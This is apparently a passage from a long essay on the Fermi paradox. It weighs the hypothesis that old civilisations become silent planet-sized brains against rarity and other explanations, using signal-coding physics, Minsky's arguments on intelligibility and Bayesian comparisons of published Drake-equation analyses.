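The apparent temperature of the glow depends on the power $P$, the distance $d$, and the areas $A_t$ and $A_r$ of the transmitter and receiver. With the same constant $\sigma$ as in the cooling calculation,

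$$T^4=\frac{\pi}{\sigma}\,\frac{d^2P}{A_tA_r}$$

Suppose two planet-sized brains, each as wide as the Earth, are 10 light-years apart and use their whole faces as antennas. By this formula, a beam of just 36 watts between them would have the colour of sunlight and could carry about 9 × 10²⁰ bits a second. With antennas 1 km across, the same beam would have an apparent temperature of about 73 million K, far hotter than the surface of any star. So a signal that looks like ordinary starlight needs enormous antennas.

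There are other ways to tell such a signal from nature. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that the gas and dust between stars block some frequencies more than others. An efficient sender would avoid those frequencies, so the signal's spectrum would have sharp edges where a natural one fades gradually. The sender would also gain little by using the whole spectrum, since a laser in a narrow band already offers some 10 billion separate modes for encoding. Lachmann and colleagues called their result a thought experiment because it gives the limit without showing how to reach it.

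The result also depends on the receiver. To extract all the information, the receiver must measure each photon's exact direction or position as well as its energy and timing. For receivers that can't do this, or for a broadcast to receivers whose locations the sender doesn't know, the best signal has the spectrum of a black body in one-dimensional space. At low photon energies, ordinary thermal radiation weakens in proportion to the square of the energy, whereas the one-dimensional kind levels off, so an astronomer who knew what to look for could tell them apart.

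Perfect disguise is therefore possible only for messages between parties who share a code and know each other's positions. We would probably miss these messages anyway, because a beam from one planet to another would not reach us, whatever its spectrum.

A message meant for strangers needs repetition and obvious structure, which Shannon-optimal coding removes. Black-body coding would also waste energy in a beacon that shines in all directions, because each photon takes far more energy than a radio photon. A sender who wanted attention would do better to concentrate the power in a very narrow spectral line or a very short pulse, though *Strategies and Advice* warns against assuming that aliens would choose the same methods as we would.

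The signal in *Contact* shows how a message could be both easy to notice and rich in information. Its top layer is a repeated series of prime numbers, which no known natural process produces. Beneath that lies a copy of an early television broadcast from Earth, and beneath that are thousands of pages of instructions, with a primer for reading them hidden in another property of the wave. The signal is fictional, but its engineering is ordinary. *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025), a physics survey that also discusses alien messages, similarly assumes that senders would adapt to their audience. Aliens "would know better than to address us 'babies'" as they address each other, and would repeat their messages at intervals without waiting for a reply, since any single one would probably arrive when nobody was listening. Efficient coding can explain why we overhear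 nothing, but not why nobody has sent us anything simpler.

### Ideas we could not follow

Some writers treat the gap in understanding as obvious. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* calls it "preposterous" to contemplate communication with civilisations a billion years older than ours. This is a judgement about plausibility, and the paper doesn't explain which ideas would be impossible to communicate.

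Minsky (1985) took the opposite view in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, a chapter also known as *Why Intelligent Aliens Will Be Intelligible*. He thought we could converse with aliens who were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours, though in 1971 he had doubted that anyone could tell an advanced signal from noise.

Minsky's first reason was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so a mind that can reuse the same machinery on many problems has an advantage. Dividing the world into objects makes this possible. A scene with 50 features allows a quadrillion combinations of them, and a mind that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. He expected aliens to use goals, causes, plans and memories for similar reasons.

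Minsky also argued that simple ideas are so few that different minds will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined the simplest Turing machines, the abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a process that almost counts must be far more complicated than counting.

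Arithmetic is just as rigid. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3, and arithmetic would be useless for keeping track of real things. So any evolving mind should arrive at the same arithmetic as ours. Minsky thought that a conversation could start with arithmetic and grow, as in LINCOS, the mathematician Hans Freudenthal's scheme for talking to aliens, which builds from elementary mathematics to social ideas.

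Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and the experiment is biased. Turing machines work by writing strings of symbols, so lengthening a string is naturally one of the simplest things they do. He also accepted that his principle must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. Above all, he conceded that communication with beings far beyond us might not be feasible, because scarcity might shape only the early stages of a mind's development.

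That concession may be larger than necessary for planet-sized brains, which would still face scarcity. Sandberg's Zeus would have to strictly limit how much information it erased. Whatever it thought about, it would need to keep accounts of energy, space and time, and Minsky expected such accounts to survive as a kind of "universal currency". We might understand nothing about it except these accounts, but that would still allow a limited conversation that we could detect.

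The science writer Michael Chorost, whose views are discussed on the site Centauri Dreams, worries that we may lack the brain structures to understand a much older culture. He compares this to explaining reading and writing to someone who has never encountered either. But he takes some hope from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that since the invention of the scientific method, humans can in principle explain anything if they make the effort. The site's own view is more doubtful, because even our best methods might not reveal what an older civilisation wants. Both could be right, since Deutsch's claim is stronger for how an alien machine works than for why anyone built it.

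The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar point about motives in reply to Tipler's claim that aliens would send probes across the Galaxy. He wrote that he had enough trouble predicting the people closest to him, and that he'd be damned if he could "state with certainty" what an extraterrestrial might do (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *SETI?*, 2005).

Gould's refusal counts as much against anyone who is sure that old minds lose interest in us as it does against Tipler's confidence. It also explains less of the silence than it seems to. If it meant even odds that each mind would contact us, ten independent minds would all stay quiet only about one time in a thousand. Ignorance about motives helps the hypothesis only if all old minds are alike in some way that we can't foresee. Gould himself favoured searching, and according to the online encyclopaedia daviddarling.info, he was one of four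 evolutionists who signed a petition supporting SETI.

A more radical proposal is that we couldn't perceive the aliens at all. The philosopher Vojin Rakić (2024), in *A non-anthropocentric solution to the Fermi paradox*, called this the "lasting human epistemological limitations solution". Hale (2025), in *New Answer To The Fermi Paradox?*, publicised it as the "cognitive horizon hypothesis".

Rakić objects that all earlier answers are human-centred, including the idea that advanced aliens have become undetectable. He thinks there may be beings all around us that we cannot perceive, perhaps because they exist in dimensions of space or time that we can't access. They need not be cleverer than us, or even sentient. He compares us to bugs and worms, which are affected by human behaviour but don't perceive humans the way we perceive each other.

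Rakić's proposal gives the planet-sized brain hypothesis no real support. His beings have no need to grow, whereas a planet-sized computer is made of ordinary matter, and instruments can measure its mass and temperature. The proposal also doesn't explain the silence. Rakić argues that intelligent life is probably common because the Earth is probably typical. But if it is, many other civilisations should also consist of ordinary matter, and imperceptible beings wouldn't explain why we don't see those civilisations. The idea also seems hard to test, since he allows that we might or might not feel the effects of such beings.

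### People and ants

If a mismatch in speed, code or ideas would not stop a mind that wanted to reach us, then the explanation for the silence depends mostly on indifference. The usual version of this argument is Ćirković and Bradbury's suggestion that vast minds have little need to talk to us. The comparison with ants makes it persuasive, but that comparison deserves a closer look because people are not uniformly indifferent to ants.

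Math Scholar's *Where are the extraterrestrials?* lists "humans are ants" among the standard answers to Fermi. It replies that even if 99.99 per cent of aliens had no interest in primitive societies, it is hardly credible that none would be interested. Some people devote their lives to studying ants, including Edward O. Wilson, the best-known ant biologist of the twentieth century and another of the evolutionists who signed the petition.

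Defenders can answer that objection by saying that a merged mind has no individuals. But a large enough mind could be almost wholly indifferent to us and still talk to us. Even slowed down about three million times, as its cold surface would require, Zeus could perform about 10³⁴ operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁸, a high estimate, Zeus could run a million human-sized correspondents on about a ten-billionth of its capacity. A person who gave ants the same share of a lifetime would think about them for a quarter of a second. Zeus would also have enough power to send a signal, since the 10-megawatt beacon Tipler used for comparison would take a thousandth of its heat budget. The beacon would take a far smaller fraction of the heat budget of a brain running on sunlight.

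One reply from defenders is that studying ants is different from communicating with them. Most ant biologists want to learn what ants do when nobody interferes, and a curious mind might likewise watch us and say nothing. The distinction isn't perfect, since biologists have also laid trails of the chemicals that ants use, and the ants followed them. Even so, the reply explains how a mind could be interested in us and stay silent. But it makes the mind a watcher, which brings back the zoo hypothesis.

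Minsky's chapter contains another reply, though he was writing about humans and animals. He thought it would make sense to try to speak to any animal that learned to solve new, hard problems, but not if we could solve the same problems trillions of times faster. By that standard, a mind trillions of times more capable than ours would have no reason to speak to us. It could still want to know things about us that it couldn't work out, such as our history. A mind that could simulate the history of every inhabited planet in enough detail wouldn't need to ask us, but nobody has shown that even a planet-sized computer could do that.

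Other civilisations may also not have had time to answer. The Earth's strong radio signals date from about 1930, so by 2026 a reply could have reached us only from within about 48 light-years. At the local density of stars, that region contains roughly 1,000 systems. *A Mini Review* suggests that aliens could infer life on Earth much earlier from its atmosphere and the changing colour of its vegetation, but they couldn't learn from these signs that we have radio telescopes. The short time available for a reply is a good reason not to read much into the lack of one, but it applies equally to small civilisations and doesn't explain why nobody built a beacon for newcomers in general.

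Most of these replies work only if they hold for every old mind, and light delay makes it hard for those minds to maintain a common policy. Wright and colleagues argued that a civilisation spread over many stars can't keep a single culture, because messages take too long to travel between them. A ruler could not hope to control colonies farther away than light could travel in his lifetime.

Slow minds might escape this difficulty. If a mind revised its opinions only once in a million years, it could exchange messages with a neighbour 10,000 light-years away 50 times before either changed its view. A Galaxy of very slow minds could therefore agree to leave us alone and keep the agreement. But the silence would then depend on no faster mind ever breaking that agreement.

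### What strangeness cannot hide

We might be able to notice a mind even if we could never understand it. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that alien technology might be as unrecognisable to us as a passenger jet is to a group of primates in Africa. But the primates can still see and hear the jet, and ants can notice a plough going through their nest without knowing what it is.

The Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky based *Roadside Picnic* on this difference. Aliens visit six places on Earth, show no interest in people and leave behind objects that nobody can explain. No one learns what the aliens wanted, but everyone knows the visit happened.

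We may already have seen traces of such minds and mistaken them for natural phenomena. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) takes this worry from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers must treat anything not clearly artificial as natural, and each new theory makes it harder to prove that a signal is deliberate. A hot planet-sized brain on its own could pass for an old white dwarf, and astronomers rightly prefer dusty galaxies to Dyson spheres when both fit the data. The paper nevertheless doubts that such mistakes can explain the whole silence. It expects that we would recognise many alien activities immediately, and that we could not have missed some of them, such as the settlement of planets in our own Solar System long ago.

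An unfamiliar way of thinking could explain why we have received no messages, but it would not change a computer's mass, cool its radiators or remove its probes from the asteroid belt. Low power hides such a brain from infrared surveys, and small size might hide its probes. Neither depends on how the brain thinks, so a mind as easy to understand as our own could be hidden in the same way.

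## How much the silence supports the hypothesis

We could not detect a cold planet-sized brain with a few dormant probes, so a Galaxy containing one would look the same to us as an empty one. The hypothesis is therefore fully consistent with the silence, but critics doubt that this counts in its favour.

### What a failed search can show

In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, Kipping and Wright (2023) use probability to express the objection that such ideas can't be tested. Aliens have what they call an "unbounded avoidance capacity", because a sufficiently elusive or advanced alien could have escaped any search that found nothing. They measure how much we learn from a search with the Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the result if some of the targets have aliens, divided by its probability if none do. A factor of 1 means we learned nothing, and a factor of one tenth is strong evidence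 against aliens.

Suppose a search covers $n$ targets, never gives a false alarm, and has a probability $t$ of detecting aliens where they exist. If it finds nothing, and if any share of inhabited targets was equally likely beforehand, their formula reduces to

$$K = \frac{1-(1-t)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,t}$$

A perfect search, with $t=1$, needs only nine empty targets to bring $K$ down to one tenth. If $t$ is one in a thousand, it takes about 10,000. As $t$ approaches zero, $K$ approaches 1 for any fixed number of empty targets. Nobody can say what $t$ is for minds of unknown abilities, so a defender who lowers $t$ after every failed search makes the searches irrelevant.

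A second charge is that people tailored the hypothesis to the evidence. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord complain that writers entertain such ideas because they would explain the silence, not because they are plausible in their own right. This is only partly fair. Dick argued for the growth of intelligence from cultural evolution, and Sandberg's physics of large computers would be the same if the sky were full of signals. The charge applies better to the later claims that such minds would not call us and would not spread. An idea designed to fit the silence may still be true, but it needs other evidence because the fit doesn't support it.

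Defenders can reply that some versions of the hypothesis make testable predictions. If civilisations migrate to the cold, there should be engineering works at the rims of galaxies. The aestivation version already has a problem, because nobody has seen sleeping civilisations protecting their resources. Finding a million-year-old civilisation that still ran a radio beacon, or confirming a Dyson sphere, would count heavily against even the basic version, which holds that practically every old civilisation falls quiet.

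So the hypothesis can be refuted, though the same discoveries would refute the view that we are alone. To confirm it, astronomers would have to find a brain. Kipping and Wright recommend looking for anything that known natural processes can't produce, and only then asking whether aliens or some undiscovered natural process made it. This search would miss a hot brain that resembles an old white dwarf, because it would look like something known natural processes produce.

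### Three explanations compared

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh explanations against one another. Each starts with a prior, its probability before we consider the evidence. Multiplying the prior by the chance that the explanation gave to what we observed, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent, gives its posterior probability. Consider three explanations:

- **Rarity:** civilisations are so rare that there are none for us to notice.
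- **Shared silence:** there are 1,000 civilisations, and one cause keeps all of them quiet.
- **Separate silences:** there are 1,000 civilisations, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of escaping our notice.

The first two explanations make silence certain, while the third gives it a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. Suppose the priors are 30, 10 and 60 per cent, which deliberately favours the third explanation, separate silences. Multiplying each prior by the probability of silence gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.000026, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the first row of the table. The other rows change either the priors or the chance that each civilisation escapes notice under the third explanation.

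| Priors: rarity, shared, separate | Chance that each escapes notice | Rarity | Shared silence | Separate silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 99% | 75% | 25% | 0.006% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 99% | 25% | 75% | 0.006% |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 99% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 99.9% | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 99.99% | 32% | 11% | 58% |

In the first row, the silence supports a shared cause, raising its probability from 10 to 25 per cent. But it raises the probability of rarity by the same factor of two and a half, because both gain only from the elimination of the third explanation. Rarity therefore remains three times as probable as a shared cause. Further silence cannot change that ratio, because silence was certain under both explanations. In the second row, where their priors are swapped, a shared cause is three times as probable as rarity.

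The silence gives less support to a shared cause that allows exceptions. If the exceptions made complete silence only 37 per cent likely, the cause's posterior probability in the first row would fall from 25 to 11 per cent.

The last two rows show that the silence is strong evidence against separate silences only if we would have noticed an exception, and we may well have missed one that sent radio signals. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model each habitable planet as moving at random, forwards or backwards, through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive interstellar signals. Humanity has been in its Space Age for about 65 years. We would have heard from another planet only if its signals arrived in those years and it lay within some maximum range. Spahn and Teufl consider a range of hundreds of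 light-years generous.

They then drew the model's parameters at random from wide ranges. Even if habitable planets are common, the median probability that we would have received a signal by now was under 42 per cent. It fell to under 6 per cent if life elsewhere typically takes about 4.5 billion years to reach its Space Age, as ours did. A quiet radio sky is therefore roughly what we should expect even if nobody is hiding. However, the model leaves out travel, so it doesn't answer Hart's argument.

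### Where the priors come from

Since the silence doesn't distinguish rarity from a shared cause, we need other evidence to decide between them. The planet-sized brain hypothesis requires its five premises to be true, and also that such minds stay at home. If each of these six claims had an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all six were true would be less than 5 per cent. The premises may support one another, which would raise the figure, but they also have to hold for practically every civilisation. Planet-sized brains are also only one possible shared cause, so the 25 per cent in the first row would have to be divided among all such causes, including a physical limit on interstellar travel.

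In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev calls the rarity of civilisations the "cleanest" explanation for the silence because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to show perfect coordination, secrecy or restraint. But something must make civilisations rare, and Ćirković thinks recent science has made such rarity harder to believe. Astronomers keep finding planets, biologists have found microbes that tolerate extreme conditions, and life appeared on Earth soon after the planet formed, which he counts as strong support for life elsewhere.

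Sandberg, Drexler and Ord answer the last point with a selection effect. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, it can appear only on planets where life started early. Observers would then find that life started early on their own planet even if it hardly ever began elsewhere.

### Ranges instead of single guesses

People usually use one best guess for each of the Drake equation's seven factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this treats wild guesses as certainties and creates most of the paradox.

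"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the error of using single estimates for uncertain factors with an imaginary equation. The equation has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at any star, and so an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

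For the Drake equation itself, they first recombined the guesses in the published literature at random. The typical result was 100 civilisations in the Galaxy, but 30 per cent of results were below one. Then they set their own ranges. They let the rate of star formation vary from 1 to 100 a year, and the time a civilisation stays detectable from 100 to 10 billion years. The widest range by far was for the rate at which life originates, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They chose this range because so little is known about the volume of suitable chemicals on a young planet or the speed of the necessary reactions.

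The average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy was then 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The average is so much higher because a minority of crowded galaxies dominates it. The first row below gives the probabilities that we are alone, defined as an expected number below one. The other rows show how each kind of silence changes them.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
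|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signal from 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a large infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published guess, uncertainty about the origin of life is enough to give a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

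This weakens the case for any exotic explanation. If an empty Galaxy had about even odds from the start, the silence is no great surprise, and we don't have to suppose that all aliens share a habit. If the earlier comparison uses their 52 per cent as the prior for rarity, with 5 per cent for a shared silence and 43 per cent for separate ones, then taking the silence into account raises rarity to 91 per cent and shared silence to 9.

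Their analysis also bears on the idea that civilisations soon become undetectable. Taking the silence into account cut the median estimate of how long they stay detectable by a factor of about two at most, but cut the median share of habitable planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. When one quantity is much more uncertain than the rest, a lower-than-expected result mostly lowers the estimate of that quantity.

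However, the calculation does not refute the planet-sized brain hypothesis. It assumes that between 1 and 100 per cent of intelligent civilisations become detectable, whereas the hypothesis implies a far smaller share at any given time. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord concede that their conclusion about which factor is low could change if the detectable share turned out to be radically uncertain. Defenders of the hypothesis would say it is, but they would need an independent reason for such a wide range, comparable to the one chemistry gives for the origin of life.

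Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the calculation ignores one known civilisation, our own. The equation covers every civilisation, so a set of factors that makes even one extremely unlikely fits the evidence badly. If the expected number in the observable universe is $n$, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$, which falls below 5 per cent when $n$ is under 0.051. They reran the model and discarded everything below that limit:

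| Chance that we are alone | Their rerun of the original model | With the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| In the Galaxy | 48% | 32% |
| In the observable universe | 26% | 2.4% |

Whether this is right depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, had already argued that it doesn't set such a limit. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so most regions of that size could be empty, and we would necessarily find ourselves in one that wasn't. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that the question is still debated. The Galaxy matters more than the universe for interpreting the silence, because a civilisation billions of light-years away would be no easier to detect even if it almost certainly existed. Even Baak and Snoek's lower figure leaves a one-in-three chance that we are alone in the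 Galaxy.

The shape of the prior also matters. Lacki warns in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) that the silence may hardly change our conclusions if the prior puts very little weight on the range that the silence can test.

### A more ordinary Galaxy

Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) explains the silence by denying that civilisations grow without limit. His principle of "radical mundanity" is to prefer the least extreme explanation that physics allows. He assumes that technology levels off not far beyond ours, with no leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations near that level. He puts the number at about 100,000, a midpoint on a logarithmic scale between one and tens of billions.

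On Corbet's view there are no planet-sized brains, because nobody can build one or nobody needs that much power. A natural limit would apply to every species whatever its biology or politics, so his explanation is another shared cause of the silence. It has the same advantage as the planet-sized brain hypothesis in the three-way comparison, but doesn't require minds to merge or lose interest in us.

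His evidence for a ceiling is thin. He cites a study that found papers and patents becoming less disruptive, slowing progress in computer chips, and a fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. But a few decades in one country are weak evidence for a limit that has to hold for millions of years, and humanity's total power use is still growing. Kipping and Lewis had dismissed a universal ceiling close to our own level as a "strong, contrived and unfounded assumption".

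They also question whether a modest number of civilisations is really the ordinary case. In their model, the fraction $F$ of possible sites that are occupied settles at

$$F=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which civilisations arise at a site divided by the rate at which they die out. A large $\lambda$ fills nearly every site and a tiny one leaves nearly all of them empty. Corbet's 100,000 civilisations among 100 billion stars need a $\lambda$ of about one in a million. Nobody knows how small it could be. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere across 100 powers of ten, the ten that give between one and ten billion civilisations would have a 10 per cent chance. That is a low prior, but no lower than the one for shared silence in the first row of the comparison.

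Corbet anticipates this objection and argues that being alone would make us extraordinary. Kipping and Lewis offer a good counterexample. Before anyone had studied other planets, assuming that Earth is typical would have suggested that most planets have liquid water on their surfaces. But we live on a planet with surface water because we couldn't be here otherwise.

Corbet calls his treatment of probes possibly the weakest link in his argument. He proposes that civilisations stop exploring when the fear that their probes might get out of control outweighs their interest in finding yet another society much like their own. If that happened after 100 encounters, an explorer whose probes spread at a thousandth of light speed would stop after nearly two million years, about 1,800 light-years from home, having covered a thousandth of the Galaxy. But if all 100,000 civilisations did the same, the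 average star system would have received probes from about 100 of them. Boredom would therefore limit how far each civilisation explores, but it doesn't explain why no probes came here. A better explanation is Corbet's other suggestion, that civilisations detect their neighbours' stray radio signals first and never bother to send probes.

That suggestion can also be tested. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet like ours from about 650 light-years away. At his assumed density, about ten civilisations would lie within that distance. If all of them leak signals as strongly as we do and a thorough search detects none, a population of 100,000 becomes very unlikely. With 10,000 civilisations, the same search should find only about one, so detecting none would prove little.
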